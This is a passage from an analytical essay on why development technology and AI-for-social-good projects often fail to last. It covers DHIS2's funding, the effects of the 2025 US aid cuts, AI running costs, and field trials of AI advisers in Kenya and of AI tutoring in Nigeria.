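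A long-term local team addresses both technical and institutional sustainability. When a server fails in Kampala, the ministry can call people there who have worked on the system for years and expect to keep doing so. A typical grant lasts two or three years, which is too short to train one doctoral student.

But observers picked out DHIS2 after it had succeeded. Other projects may have trained local people just as patiently and disappeared without leaving a strategy document. The HISP Centre says that two logistics systems for medicines, including the open-source OpenLMIS, are declining as funders withdraw. It has an interest in saying so, because it offers DHIS2 as a replacement. If it is right, an open-source licence is not enough to keep software in use.

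DHIS2 still depends on foreign money. Its funders have put almost $130 million into the platform since 2010, or between $8 million and $9 million a year. That is a little over $100,000 a year for each country that uses it nationally, not counting servers and staff in the country. This is cheap for national software, but somebody has to pay it every year. Those who attended DHIS2's investors' meeting in September 2025 included the Gates Foundation, the vaccine fund Gavi, the Global Fund and the Norwegian aid agency Norad (DHIS2, 2025).

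When funding began to fall in late 2024, the centre cut its core staff by 15 per cent. It is now testing a voluntary fee that organisations would add to their budgets for DHIS2 work. The fee and other paid services are supposed to cover a quarter of the cost of developing the core software by 2027. Donors would still have to pay for most of the rest. Rich countries are also adopting the software, but their purchasing rules make it hard for them to contribute to something they can download for free. In August 2026, DHIS2 (2026) announced a further £4 million over three years from the Wellcome Trust for its work on climate and health.

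### The aid cuts of 2025 as a test

In January 2025, the US government froze foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. Think Global Health (2025) reports an estimate that worldwide aid for health fell by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and American health aid by 67 per cent. This was the closest ICTD has come to a test of sustainability, because the money stopped almost everywhere at once, for reasons unrelated to the quality of any system.

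In DHIS2's *Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025), the HISP Centre's local groups report that many systems belonging to a single project or programme had shut down, while all the national health information systems were still online with local staff. DATIM, the American HIV programme's global database, went offline overnight. Elsewhere, tuberculosis data collection stopped because American projects had paid the data collectors.

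The makers of the software ran this informal survey only about two months after the freeze. A February survey by the Health Data Collaborative had much worse results, with only a third of the reported systems fully operational. But 90 per cent of its respondents were from outside government, so their answers were probably mostly about donors' own projects. Both surveys may be accurate, but for different systems.

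Kenya's experience suggests that a health system can stay online after officials lose access to its data. *Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (Muchangi, 2025) reported that the government managed most of its health platforms, but that organisations funded by USAID ran the servers. In March, officials complained that they had lost access to the underlying data, which they needed for any new analysis. Clinics may still have been able to enter figures that nobody in the capital could analyse. The ministry announced in April that patient data were safe on its own servers, but its report of 10 March had listed the national DHIS2 system and KenyaEMR, the electronic patient records, among platforms with gaps in maintenance. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) also mentioned media reports that the DHIS2 data were inaccessible.

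Smaller payments mattered as well. Tantum, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 330 health workers at 34 facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025 for *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (2026). Staff at some facilities said the internet connection USAID had paid for no longer worked, which made electronic patient records slow and awkward to use. The software was intact and the staff knew how to use it. Tantum and colleagues did not check whether the cuts caused each change, and they had no measurements from before the cuts.

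| System | Who had been paying | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DATIM, the American HIV database | US government | Switched off |
| National DHIS2 systems | Ministries and several donors | Stayed online, with gaps where American money had paid staff |
| KenyaEMR patient records | Mostly the US government | Ministry lost access in March 2025; in wide use again by 2026 |
| Demographic and Health Surveys, in over 90 countries | Mainly USAID | Contract cancelled; philanthropists are paying for up to three more years |
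| Livestock disease reporting in Ethiopia | Foreign donors | Suspended |
| Mother and child health records in Sri Lanka | Sri Lankan government | Kept running |

The survey programme's end meant the loss of a website, and *When health data go dark* also warns of gaps in basic facts about health across whole populations. Powell and Badiee (2026) report in *A Year After USAID* that the programme's long-term future is still uncertain.

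Systems that a single foreign donor paid for mostly stopped or faltered, while systems with local staff and several sources of money mostly continued. This is good evidence that the source of money matters, and it agrees with the telecentre findings, which came from much smaller systems. It is weaker evidence that local ownership matters, because the national systems were also older and simpler, collecting monthly totals that cost less to gather than patient records, and ministries needed them every day. Gavi and the Global Fund were also still paying, so nobody knows how many national systems would survive without any donors.

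The national systems did not collapse later in the year either. DHIS2's *HISP Centre releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports that seven countries launched new national health systems on the software in 2025.

*The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech*, an opinion article on the development news site Devex, argues that poor countries never owned most of their digital health systems and were only renting them. Kenya's recovery partly fits this argument. Its health minister, Aden Duale, called in May 2025 for locally managed data systems. A year later, *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities* (Njaaga, 2026) reported that KenyaEMR was running in more than 2,300 facilities on equipment inside Kenya. Amazon supplies the equipment, and Palladium, an international consulting firm, installed it. The data no longer leave the country,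 but the ministry still depends on two foreign companies.

### What AI adds to the bill

An AI system has all the costs on Keniston's list, plus some that a telecentre never had. FAIR Forward admits that in several of its AI projects for governments, neither it nor its partner had a sound plan for operating and maintaining the system after launch. In one case, the supplier kept the application running for free after its contract ended, through the period when people needed it most, and then the service shut down in disorder.

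The most visible new cost is access to a model. A charity that builds an advice service on a commercial language model usually pays the provider for each piece of text the model reads or writes, so the bill grows with the number of users. A kiosk's main cost was the same however many people came. The charity also often pays in dollars but collects its income in a local currency that may lose value.

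Providers also retire old models, usually with notice. A small team then has to move to a replacement that may answer the same question differently. Instructions that kept the old model from recommending a banned pesticide, for example, may not work as well on the new one, so the team has to rerun its test questions and correct what has changed. Telecentres also had to replace PCs that wore out, but a foreign company didn't set the date.

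Predictive models need retraining as conditions change. The HISP Centre is developing Chap, a tool that forecasts weather-dependent diseases. Such forecasts need a steady supply of recent case numbers, so an aid cut that stops clinics from reporting also makes the forecasts less reliable. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* warned that dismantling USAID put similar systems at risk.

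Someone also has to monitor the answers, because users may not spot the wrong ones. Suppose a service gives 240,000 answers a year, and one in a hundred is seriously wrong. An expert who checks 2 per cent of all answers will see about 48 of the 2,400 bad ones. That is enough to estimate the error rate and to spot a sudden rise after the model changes, but the other roughly 2,350 bad answers will still reach farmers.

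Two developments make it easier to keep a project running. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly, so a service that was too expensive two years ago may now be affordable. Developers have also published "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A partner with its own copy can keep using the version it has tested, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise its price.

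Running a model takes equipment and skill, however. The HISP Centre expects countries to choose between buying specialised processors for a national data centre, renting them from a cloud company, and using small models that run on ordinary computers. Renting makes a country depend on a foreign supplier again, although changing the company that hosts an open model is easier than replacing a model that only one company sells. DHIS2 is in a similar position, since the software is free but the people who maintain it must be paid.

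### A five-year budget for a small advice service

The figures below are invented to illustrate the costs, and real prices and wages vary widely. A charity answers farmers' questions by text message. Its 5,000 users each ask four questions a month, for a total of 240,000 a year. A commercial model costs one cent per question in the first year, and the price halves every year after that. Sending the texts costs three cents per question. A pilot grant provides $135,000. From the third year, the district farm office contributes $10,000 a year and users pay a dollar a year each, which optimistically assumes that everyone pays.

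| US dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the service | 40,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinator and part-time technician | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Farm expert who checks answers | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Training front-line staff | 8,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Text messages | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
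| Hosting | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Model fees | 2,400 | 1,200 | 600 | 300 | 150 |
| Moving to a new model | 0 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total cost | 90,000 | 43,800 | 49,200 | 42,900 | 48,750 |
| Paid by the pilot grant | 90,000 | 43,800 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid locally | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 33,000 | 27,900 | 33,750 |

The grant runs out in the first weeks of year 3, just as the provider retires the first model. An evaluator who visits in year 2 would see a popular service with no debts. Over the final three years, the charity has to find another $94,650.

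Model fees come to $4,650 over the five years, less than 2 per cent of the total. In this example, falling prices hardly help, because nearly the whole shortfall would remain even if the model were free. Each move to a new model costs more than all the fees combined. The fees would matter much more for a service that held long spoken conversations. If each question cost ten cents in the first year, the model would cost as much as the coordinator and the technician, and whether the service was affordable would depend on the fall in price.

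An open-weight model does not save money at this scale either. A rented server with a suitable processor, at an assumed dollar an hour, costs $8,760 a year if it runs all the time, more than three times the first year's fees. The server would break even at 876,000 questions a year, and at twice that number a year later, when the commercial price has halved. Several charities could share one server, or the service could use a model small enough for an ordinary computer. A stronger reason to choose an open model here is that the charity could skip the forced moves in years 3 and 5, as long as the old model still answered well enough.

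The largest saving would come from giving the work to an organisation that already employs the right people. If the district farm office gave the coordinator's and technician's work to its own staff, the shortfall in year 3 would drop from $33,000 to $9,000. FAIR Forward had some success with this approach when it built a machine-learning tool with a national space agency. The agency had expertise that the responsible ministry lacked, and it could add the tool to a system it was already running. However, the farm office's staff would have less time for other duties, and the service would depend on whether the next head of the office still thought it was worth the staff's time.

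## Has AI for social good repeated ICTD's record?

In their 2020 survey, Shi and colleagues picked eight AI projects that had at least reached a field trial and recorded what had happened to each since publication. Four of them deal with the kind of problem ICTD has always worked on. They are a farm market in Uganda, a planner for anti-poaching patrols, a model that looked for lead pipes in Flint, Michigan, and a programme to prevent HIV among homeless young people in Los Angeles.

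### Four projects after publication

| Project | What it was meant to do | Field results | Position in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudu, Uganda | Match farmers with buyers across the country | Over 850 verified trades worth $1.9 million | Website unchanged since March 2018, when the grant ended |
| PAWS, Africa and Asia | Plan patrols that poachers can't predict | Rangers found signs of poaching on new routes | About to join software that rangers already used |
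| Flint pipe model | Predict which homes had lead pipes | About 70% of inspections in 2017 led to a replacement | Back in use after a setback in 2018 |
| HIV peer leaders, Los Angeles | Choose the young people who would spread advice best | 184% more information spread than with the usual method | No public sign that it continued |

Kudu, a trading platform for Ugandan farmers, followed much of ICTD's advice. Newman, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) explain in *Kudu* that these farmers often sell locally at poor prices because they know little about the national market. Computer scientists at Makerere University in Uganda developed the platform, according to BASIS, a research programme at the University of California, Davis. Licensed local brokers checked the quality of each lot, and the company AgriNet was the commercial partner. Farmers could post offers by text message from phones they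 already had.

Kudu's AI component, an algorithm that matched buyers with sellers, mattered less than its designers had hoped. Most trades came about through phone calls with human coordinators, and not every match led to a sale. Shi and colleagues concluded that an algorithm could not replace human matching in Uganda, and that combining the two might work better.

They also credited Kudu with significant scale, which seems too generous. Its trades since 2013 totalled about 0.03 per cent of Uganda's annual farm output. It had 21,000 users and about four verified trades for every hundred users. The average trade was worth more than $2,200, a large sale for a small farmer, so many of the sellers may have been traders or groups.

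Researchers tested Kudu in a randomised trial, a test that few AI projects face. J-PAL's *Building Market Linkages for Smallholder Farmers through a Digital Marketplace in Uganda* reports that they randomly chose 55 of 110 sub-counties to receive the platform, so that they could compare prices and profits. Before the trial, traders were selling maize for 29 per cent more than they had paid farmers for it, which left room for farmers to gain. But even if a digital market helps farmers, somebody has to pay the coordinators who take the calls. The local partners planned to continue after the grant ended, but the website stopped updating the month it ended.

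PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) learns from past patrol records where poachers are likely to strike, then uses game theory to plan patrol routes that are hard for poachers to predict. The first version ignored hills and rough ground. After a conservation agency invited them to walk a patrol, the researchers rewrote the planner around routes that people could follow.

Its researchers tested PAWS in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China, and reported that it often sent rangers along routes they had never used, where they found poachers' traces. This is good evidence that the routes were worth walking but weak evidence that fewer animals died, and rangers might have found something on any new route. An attempt to commercialise PAWS failed. In 2019 the team partnered with Microsoft and SMART, a tool that rangers commonly use to record patrols. In one passage of the survey, Shi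 and colleagues expected this to bring PAWS to more than 800 conservation sites, and in another to more than 600. Both figures are for sites where rangers would be able to use PAWS, and don't measure how many rangers would use it.

The Flint project began with 250 reliable records of which homes had dangerous pipes. Digging up a pipe to check it is expensive, so the researchers trained a model to pick the homes most likely to have them and improved it with each result. In 2017 the city inspected 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228. In 2018 it used a cruder method, with worse results. Some residents had objected to the selective approach because they could not see why the city had dug up a neighbour's pipe and left theirs. The city was using the model again by 2019.

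Shi and colleagues treat the poor results of 2018 as further proof that the model worked. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. Crews had already gone to the homes the model rated most likely to have lead pipes, so any method would have found fewer among the homes that remained.

In Los Angeles, shelters and drop-in centres already trained a few homeless young people as "peer leaders" who would tell their friends about HIV. They usually picked the most popular ones, whose circles of friends overlapped. The researchers' computer program picked a group who could reach more people between them. In three pilots with 173 young people, starting in spring 2016, the program's choices also led to more changes in behaviour than picking the most popular. The pilots did not measure infections.

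Majumdar and colleagues, who studied AI projects five years later, list this one as deployed. The researcher they interviewed about it said that a separate team of social work researchers had run the sessions and paid for them with its own grants. The researcher thought the centres would have loved the work to continue but could not have provided it themselves.

The other four projects in the survey were a planner for New York's shared bicycles, a public tool for detecting fake Twitter accounts, a system that warned police departments about officers at risk of misconduct, and a search tool for a university discussion forum. The forum tool ran for one more semester after its paper came out, and the other three were still running. Most of the projects that lasted had a company, a city or a police force behind them, and the Twitter tool needed little upkeep. Telecentres and health databases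 followed the same pattern. But the survey covered only eight projects, all chosen from the minority that had reached the field.

### The 72 per cent

Majumdar and colleagues write that 72 per cent of AI for social good projects never leave the research and development phase, citing *AI for social good* (Bankhwal, Bisht and colleagues, 2024), a report from the consultancy McKinsey.

McKinsey's figure comes from a survey of experts, not a count of projects. In the passage that The Living Library quotes, 72 per cent of respondents observed that *most* efforts so far had focused on research and innovation rather than adoption and scaling. This doesn't show what share of projects had that focus. If 60 per cent of projects were mainly research and every expert knew this, all of them would have agreed with the statement, even though 40 per cent of projects had gone further.

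A funding figure was similarly misquoted. The report found that 55 per cent of *grants* were for $250,000 or less. Majumdar and colleagues write that 55 per cent of *projects* receive less than that, although one project can have several grants.

McKinsey's *From job placement to disaster relief* reports that more than 82 per cent of the 600 or so uses of AI in its collection have been deployed, but that most are still in early pilots. McKinsey evidently counts a pilot as deployment, so its high figure can be consistent with its experts' gloomy opinion. In 2018, McKinsey Global Institute's *Applying artificial intelligence for social good* found real-life examples for about a third of some 160 uses, mostly in small tests.

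Two academic studies counted deployed projects, with very different results. *Come to us first*, a study led by Hongjin Lin of Harvard, drew on conversations with community organisations that work with AI teams and found that 2 of 14 projects had reached deployment. In a list that Majumdar and colleagues compiled from researchers, 23 of the 38 projects are labelled "deployed".

| Source | What it counted | Result | Main weakness |
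|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey Global Institute | About 160 possible uses of AI, in 2018 | A third had real-life examples | Mostly small tests |
| McKinsey | Over 600 uses of AI, in 2024 | Over 82% deployed | Mostly early pilots |
| Bankhwal and colleagues | Experts' opinions | 72% thought most efforts were research | Not a count of projects |
| *Come to us first* | Projects that partner organisations described | 2 of 14 deployed | Very small sample |
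| Majumdar and colleagues | Projects that researchers described | 23 of 38 deployed | Experienced researchers, loose definition |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies chose their participants. Majumdar and colleagues recruited people who had published papers about their projects, and describe them as experienced researchers with successful collaborations. Lin's team found its organisations through websites and reports in English, which probably favoured projects that had gone well enough to get publicity. That makes 2 out of 14 look even worse. But several of these projects came from student programmes or grants that lasted a few months, which was hardly enough time to finish a system.

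"Deployed" also means different things. Majumdar and colleagues define it only as successful deployment, without saying for how long or who ran the system, so it covers the HIV programme that the centres could not continue. They also apply it to a system that forecasts locust outbreaks and irrigation needs in East Africa. Elsewhere in the paper, one of them describes a locust-forecasting project that stopped after a proof of concept because an official saw it as a threat to his expertise. Perhaps only the irrigation forecasts went into use.

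As with Heeks's estimates for e-government, it is safe to conclude that many projects stall, but nobody knows what share. Researchers could get a better estimate by taking all the papers from one conference and asking each partner organisation, three years later, whether its staff still use the system.

### What researchers say goes wrong

Majumdar and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers by video between March and August 2025, for about 43 minutes each. The interviewees had worked in the field for nine years on average, and 21 of them were in the United States. Each discussed a published project and then others, especially failed ones. The interviewers, who do this kind of work at Pennsylvania State University, added five of their own projects.

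Many of the complaints were about academic publishing. Field projects take years and produce few papers. One interviewee described doctoral students who spend months on engineering to get a system deployed while their friends publish three papers a year. Another recalled having to "smuggle" field work into papers about new methods, and adding technical improvements that weren't useful because reviewers expected them. One of the study's authors admitted to including trivial theorems for the same reason.

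Partner organisations had their own reasons to hold back. Their staff were doing extra, unpaid work outside their job descriptions. One project relied on unpaid volunteers in a time zone twelve hours away and became impossible to sustain. One researcher waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found another hospital and applied for a grant with it within three months.

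A partner's leaders might be enthusiastic about a project when its staff were not. A researcher who worked on wildlife protection remembered a senior official who loved the idea of AI for conservation, but the rangers told the visitors, "We don't need AI." They wanted better shoes and better guns, because the poachers had better guns than they did.

The story is credible partly because it comes from someone who builds such systems, and it shows why an official's support is poor evidence that a project has local buy-in. It doesn't settle whether the rangers were right. Testing that would require giving some parks boots and weapons and others a patrol planner at the same cost, then comparing how much poaching the rangers stopped.

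Problems with data caused delays that the researchers had not planned for. One team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had before learning that the partner had never collected what the project needed. Another partner refused to share its records until the researchers sent a student to work there as an intern, and getting the records took the first year.

Volunteers trained by the researchers also left, and students graduated with nobody to take over their work. When ChatGPT came out, one company turned to generative AI and lost interest in a project.

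Maintenance was the hardest problem to solve with money. The wildlife researcher's team gave conservation groups grants to hire people to maintain the software, but the groups still could not maintain it. Students could not be asked to do the work because they had their own research. Larger systems needed software contracts worth millions of dollars, and the researcher thought only a company could support them.

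All this comes from the researchers, who may find it easier to blame reviewers and partners than their own designs. The study can't show which problems determine whether a project is deployed, because the interviewers did not compare the deployed projects with the others on each problem. In a rough comparison based on their list, all five security and infrastructure projects were deployed, but only two of the nine public health projects in North America were. The users of the security and infrastructure projects included Los Angeles airport, the air marshals and the Coast Guard, which have permanent budgets and staff. If the publishing system were the main obstacle, it should have held back both groups of projects about equally.

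In the list, 14 of the 17 projects outside North America are labeled "deployed", compared with 9 of the 21 within it. This goes against the common assumption that deployment is harder in poor countries, but the gap probably has more to do with which foreign projects American researchers publish and discuss than with where deployment is easier.

### What community organisations say

Partners' accounts are more about who chose the project than about publishing. For *Come to us first*, Lin's team interviewed 16 people from 15 organisations in 2023, including charities, international bodies and government agencies. The team had written to 50 organisations, and 14 replied.

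One interviewee's organisation sent a technology company several ideas for a grant. The company picked one that was not the organisation's priority, and paid for three months of help from a student team. The students built a language model for analysing policy documents and published a paper about it, but nobody at the organisation ever used the model. In another project, staff measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model of grassland quality. The funding ended after a year, before the project had produced any software.

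The two projects that reached deployment were an AI chatbot that answered farmers' questions and a platform that helped government agencies find misinformation during elections. Both began with a need that the organisation had identified. The chatbot's owners insisted that the university train their staff, and they could run it themselves when the university left. The election group hired a software company and, as the customer, could decide what it wanted. Its system used linear regression, a basic statistical method, and did not need highly trained analysts.

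Lin's team points out that both successful projects had everything its interviewees wished for, such as early involvement, training and a share in the leadership. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Organisations started 7 of the 14 projects, and five of those seven did not reach deployment. If it made no difference who started a project, there would still be about a one in four chance that both successes were among those seven.

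Most interviewees were more forgiving than one would expect from the numbers. When a project produced no system, they said they had learned something, understood their problem better, or gained publicity that helped with the next funding application. One described the "wow effect" when managers saw a model that nobody would ever use. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a project can succeed by changing how an organisation tackles a problem, even if the software disappears. That is reasonable, but it needs the same proof as any other claim of success, and people also say they learned a lot from projects that disappointed them.

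### What funders pay for

Funders set many of the conditions that both groups complain about. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) collected 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements published between 2017 and 2025 by 23 funders, including companies, foundations and governments. These covered about $410 million.

The funded projects could last from three months to five years, with a median of a year and a half. Few funders offered any support after deployment. Google's AI Impact Challenge asked applicants how they would sustain their work beyond the grant, without saying whether more money might be available. A climate programme backed by Canadian and Swedish aid agencies told applicants to find their own funding to continue their work.

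Funders routinely offered technical help, and technology companies usually gave access to their own products. Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, for example, provided time on its Azure cloud. None of the 35 documents mentioned training in how to work with communities. Funders that expected teams to involve local people mostly wanted them consulted late, after the problem and solution had been decided.

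Some funders did better. Wellcome, a British health foundation, got fewer South African applications than it expected for a mental health prize. It then planned the next round with the African Population and Health Research Center, gave teams more time, and put a person with experience of mental illness on the selection panel. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, asked applicants how local people would keep using and maintaining the data. The organisers of the Climate Change AI grants said teams were welcome to use existing algorithms, which removes one reason to invent an unnecessary method.

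Lin and colleagues read what funders wrote but did not check what the funders later paid for or how the projects turned out. They searched in English with Google, so they mostly found American funders. They took their criteria from ICTD, classing a funder's approach as "balanced" if it matched the advice of Toyama and others about community involvement, and "techno-centric" if it did not. The study is good evidence that many funders ignore ICTD's lessons, but it doesn't test whether the lessons are right.

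### Why known lessons go unheeded

One explanation is ignorance, since each new wave of technology brings in the newcomers that Heeks complained about.

But ICTD researchers knew their own field's lessons and had the same trouble. Roger Harris's 2016 article *How ICT4D Research Fails the Poor* found that ICTD researchers valued impact, but their institutions discouraged them from engaging with users and spreading their results widely. Geoff Walsham's 2017 history of the field also noted that institutions often discourage the work with practitioners that impact requires. Majumdar and colleagues cite both, and heard much the same from AI researchers with years of experience. If lack of knowledge were the cause, these researchers should have been able to avoid the problem.

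The incentives explain more, and they can lead to repeated failure even if nobody involved is cynical. If a project ends after 18 months with a good paper and no working system, the researchers still have their publication, the funder can announce that it supported AI for a good cause, and the partner has some publicity and a stronger application for the next grant. The farmers or patients who were supposed to benefit lose most, and they had no part in the agreement.

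The time scales don't match either. The ten years behind the Mankosi telecoms cooperative would take nearly seven consecutive grants of the median length in Lin and colleagues' documents, and each would require a separate application proposing something new.

Several AI conferences, including AAAI and IJCAI, now have separate tracks for socially useful work, and interviewees told Majumdar and colleagues that reviewers there were becoming more willing to accept a plain method that works in the field. A conservation programme called the Boring Fund pays for maintenance. It is too early to say whether such measures lead to more systems that last. A sceptic could point out that the special tracks still reward papers, which researchers can write long before anyone knows whether their systems will survive.

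### Which troubles are new

People who ran telecentres would have recognised most of these problems: grants that end too soon, partners with other priorities, and visitors who leave once they have their results. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI adds several of its own, though not all are equally convincing.

They present the split between keen leaders and reluctant front-line staff as an addition to what ICTD had described, but ICTD had also found it, for example among the intensive care nurses who avoided their hospital's new computer system. The strength of people's reactions to the word "AI" may be new. One interviewee met deep scepticism and high hopes at the same time, and found that neither had much to do with the kind of system on offer.

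The pace of publishing is a better candidate for a difference between the two fields. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review papers faster than journals do, so employers expect more papers. This probably makes slow field work harder to combine with publishing than it was in ICTD. The evidence is one-sided, because Majumdar and colleagues interviewed no ICTD researchers for comparison.

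Missing data is a partly new problem. Telecentre planners also assumed that information existed when it did not, but they could open a centre anyway and find out what people wanted. A team that must train a model on past records has nothing to install until it gets them. General-purpose language models ease this constraint because a team can try one before collecting any data, though it still needs local examples to check the answers.

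Majumdar and colleagues emphasize hosting most. They argue that local people could repair a mobile phone, whereas many partners lack the computers to run an AI system and can't maintain one alone. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, since local repairers never ran the phone network and the kiosks in Tamil Nadu relied on one company for support.

More computing power would not always help, either. The election group's linear regression could run on an ordinary office computer, and the conservation groups that received maintenance grants still lacked people who could do the work. Hosting matters most for large models, which few charities can run themselves, so most will have to rent one from a company.

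## Can AI supply the skills that earlier technology could not?

In the telecentre years, the World Bank's flagship report was about knowledge. The Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is titled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, and Deccan Chronicle's *World Bank Warns Developing Countries* (2026) summarized it as a warning to embrace AI or risk falling behind.

There is a serious reason to expect more from AI than from telecentres. A villager at a kiosk had to read, type, know what to look for and understand the results, often in a foreign language. Current AI can converse in many local languages, explain a point again more simply, assess a photo of a diseased leaf and carry out some tasks itself. It can therefore supply skills that the user lacks, contrary to Toyama's view that technology can't replace missing skill.

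The World Bank's *Weekly links May 1* quotes the economist Dan Björkegren, who writes that today's AI tools need a lot of human guidance, so firms in rich countries add them to the jobs of skilled staff they already employ. He suggests that AI may have different effects in low-income countries, where such staff are scarce. For example, a chatbot that a patient in London might compare with her doctor could be the only source of advice for a patient in a remote village.

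But advice is only part of what an expert provides. Somebody still has to notice the problem, ask about it, judge whether the answer fits, act on it, which may take money or medicine, and take responsibility if the advice was wrong. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice*, which is enthusiastic about AI, estimates that such services now cost about $1.50 per farmer a year, mostly for indirect expenses the model doesn't handle, such as registering farmers and getting them to use the service.

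Field trials can show how much these other jobs matter, but J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warned in February that completed studies were still scarce. Newer models have surpassed those used in every trial described below, so the trials are better evidence of what people do with AI's advice than of how good that advice can now be.

### A business adviser in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. They randomly chose who would get an AI business adviser running on GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

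Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect of the AI adviser on entrepreneurs' performance. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well before the trial did just over 15 per cent better with the adviser, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. Harvard Business School's AI Institute asks whether someone who gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one is better off than they would be without AI.

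This result is worse for weak businesses than Toyama's amplification theory predicts. Under that theory, a useful tool helps everyone who means well, and the weak only gain less, but here the weak lost. A trader who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one may follow the bad one and spend scarce money that she would have kept without the adviser.

The loss is less certain than the gap between the two groups, because it comes from splitting a modest sample and small firms' profits vary a lot. A stronger model might also do less damage, since picking badly from a list matters less if every item is sensible. But the trial was a fair test of whether advice alone can make up for weak business skills, and GPT-4's advice did not.

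### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide most of the care in such clinics. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks an officer's notes as she writes them, without being asked. It shows a green light if all is well, yellow for a minor problem, and red for a critical one. Penda tried other designs for some years before this one, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). It first used decision trees that gave reminders about common conditions, but these couldn't handle the variety of patients. From an early assistant based on a language model, Penda then learned that advice had to appear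 at the right moments, and that staff would stop reading alerts if there were too many.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 16 clinics. They assigned 52 officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial mainly measured how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that didn't clear up.

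There were 102 failures with AI (2.2 per cent of patients) and 94 without it (2.0 per cent). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23 per cent decrease, which is accurate but appears only after the researchers adjust for which clinic and officer each patient saw. The adjustment is reasonable because patients were spread very unevenly. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. But even the adjusted result could easily be due to chance, since the researchers' range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

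A co-author, Bilal Mateen, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is more than fourteen times as many as this one had. The results rule out a large benefit over two weeks but are consistent with either a small benefit or none.

The tool had a clearer effect on the officers' notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a good rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 70 per cent higher when the officer had AI. These ratings may exaggerate the improvement in care, because the panel judged the same notes that the tool checks. The researchers found no difference in treatment for the conditions they examined separately, including malaria, high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient and the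 model cost 4 cents, though neither figure includes the clinics' computers or support staff.

The panel judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of 1,000 cases with red alerts, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. Some officers may have known things about a patient that they had not written down, but this is unlikely to explain so many cases.

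Much of the advice that could have helped patients therefore never affected their treatment. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda already had regular audits, peer review and feedback for its staff, which probably left less room for improvement. They expect the same tool might do more in clinics with fewer resources. Toyama would predict the opposite, and the trial can't settle this because all 16 clinics belonged to the same well-run private network.

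### Tutoring in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone

Schools have produced the most encouraging results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a six-week after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible first-year senior secondary pupils volunteered, and a lottery decided which of them took part. Pairs of pupils shared a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. A teacher started each session with a prepared prompt, walked around the room and kept pupils on task. The teachers had three days of training and a handbook.

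The lottery winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test. The researchers equate this to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. This overstates the gain in English, because the test also covered AI and digital skills, which the programme had taught. A blog post, *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, traces the conversion to an estimate that pupils in poorer countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in literacy per school year. At that rate, the English gain of 0.23 is worth about 1.1 to 1.5 years. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their regular end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme did.

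It is harder to say how much of this came from the AI. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, or 18 hours of extra English with a teacher in the room, which the other pupils didn't get. Pupils would probably have made some of the gain by spending those hours with a good textbook. De Simone and colleagues also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but this assumes that every extra session would help as much as the first twelve, which no trial has shown.

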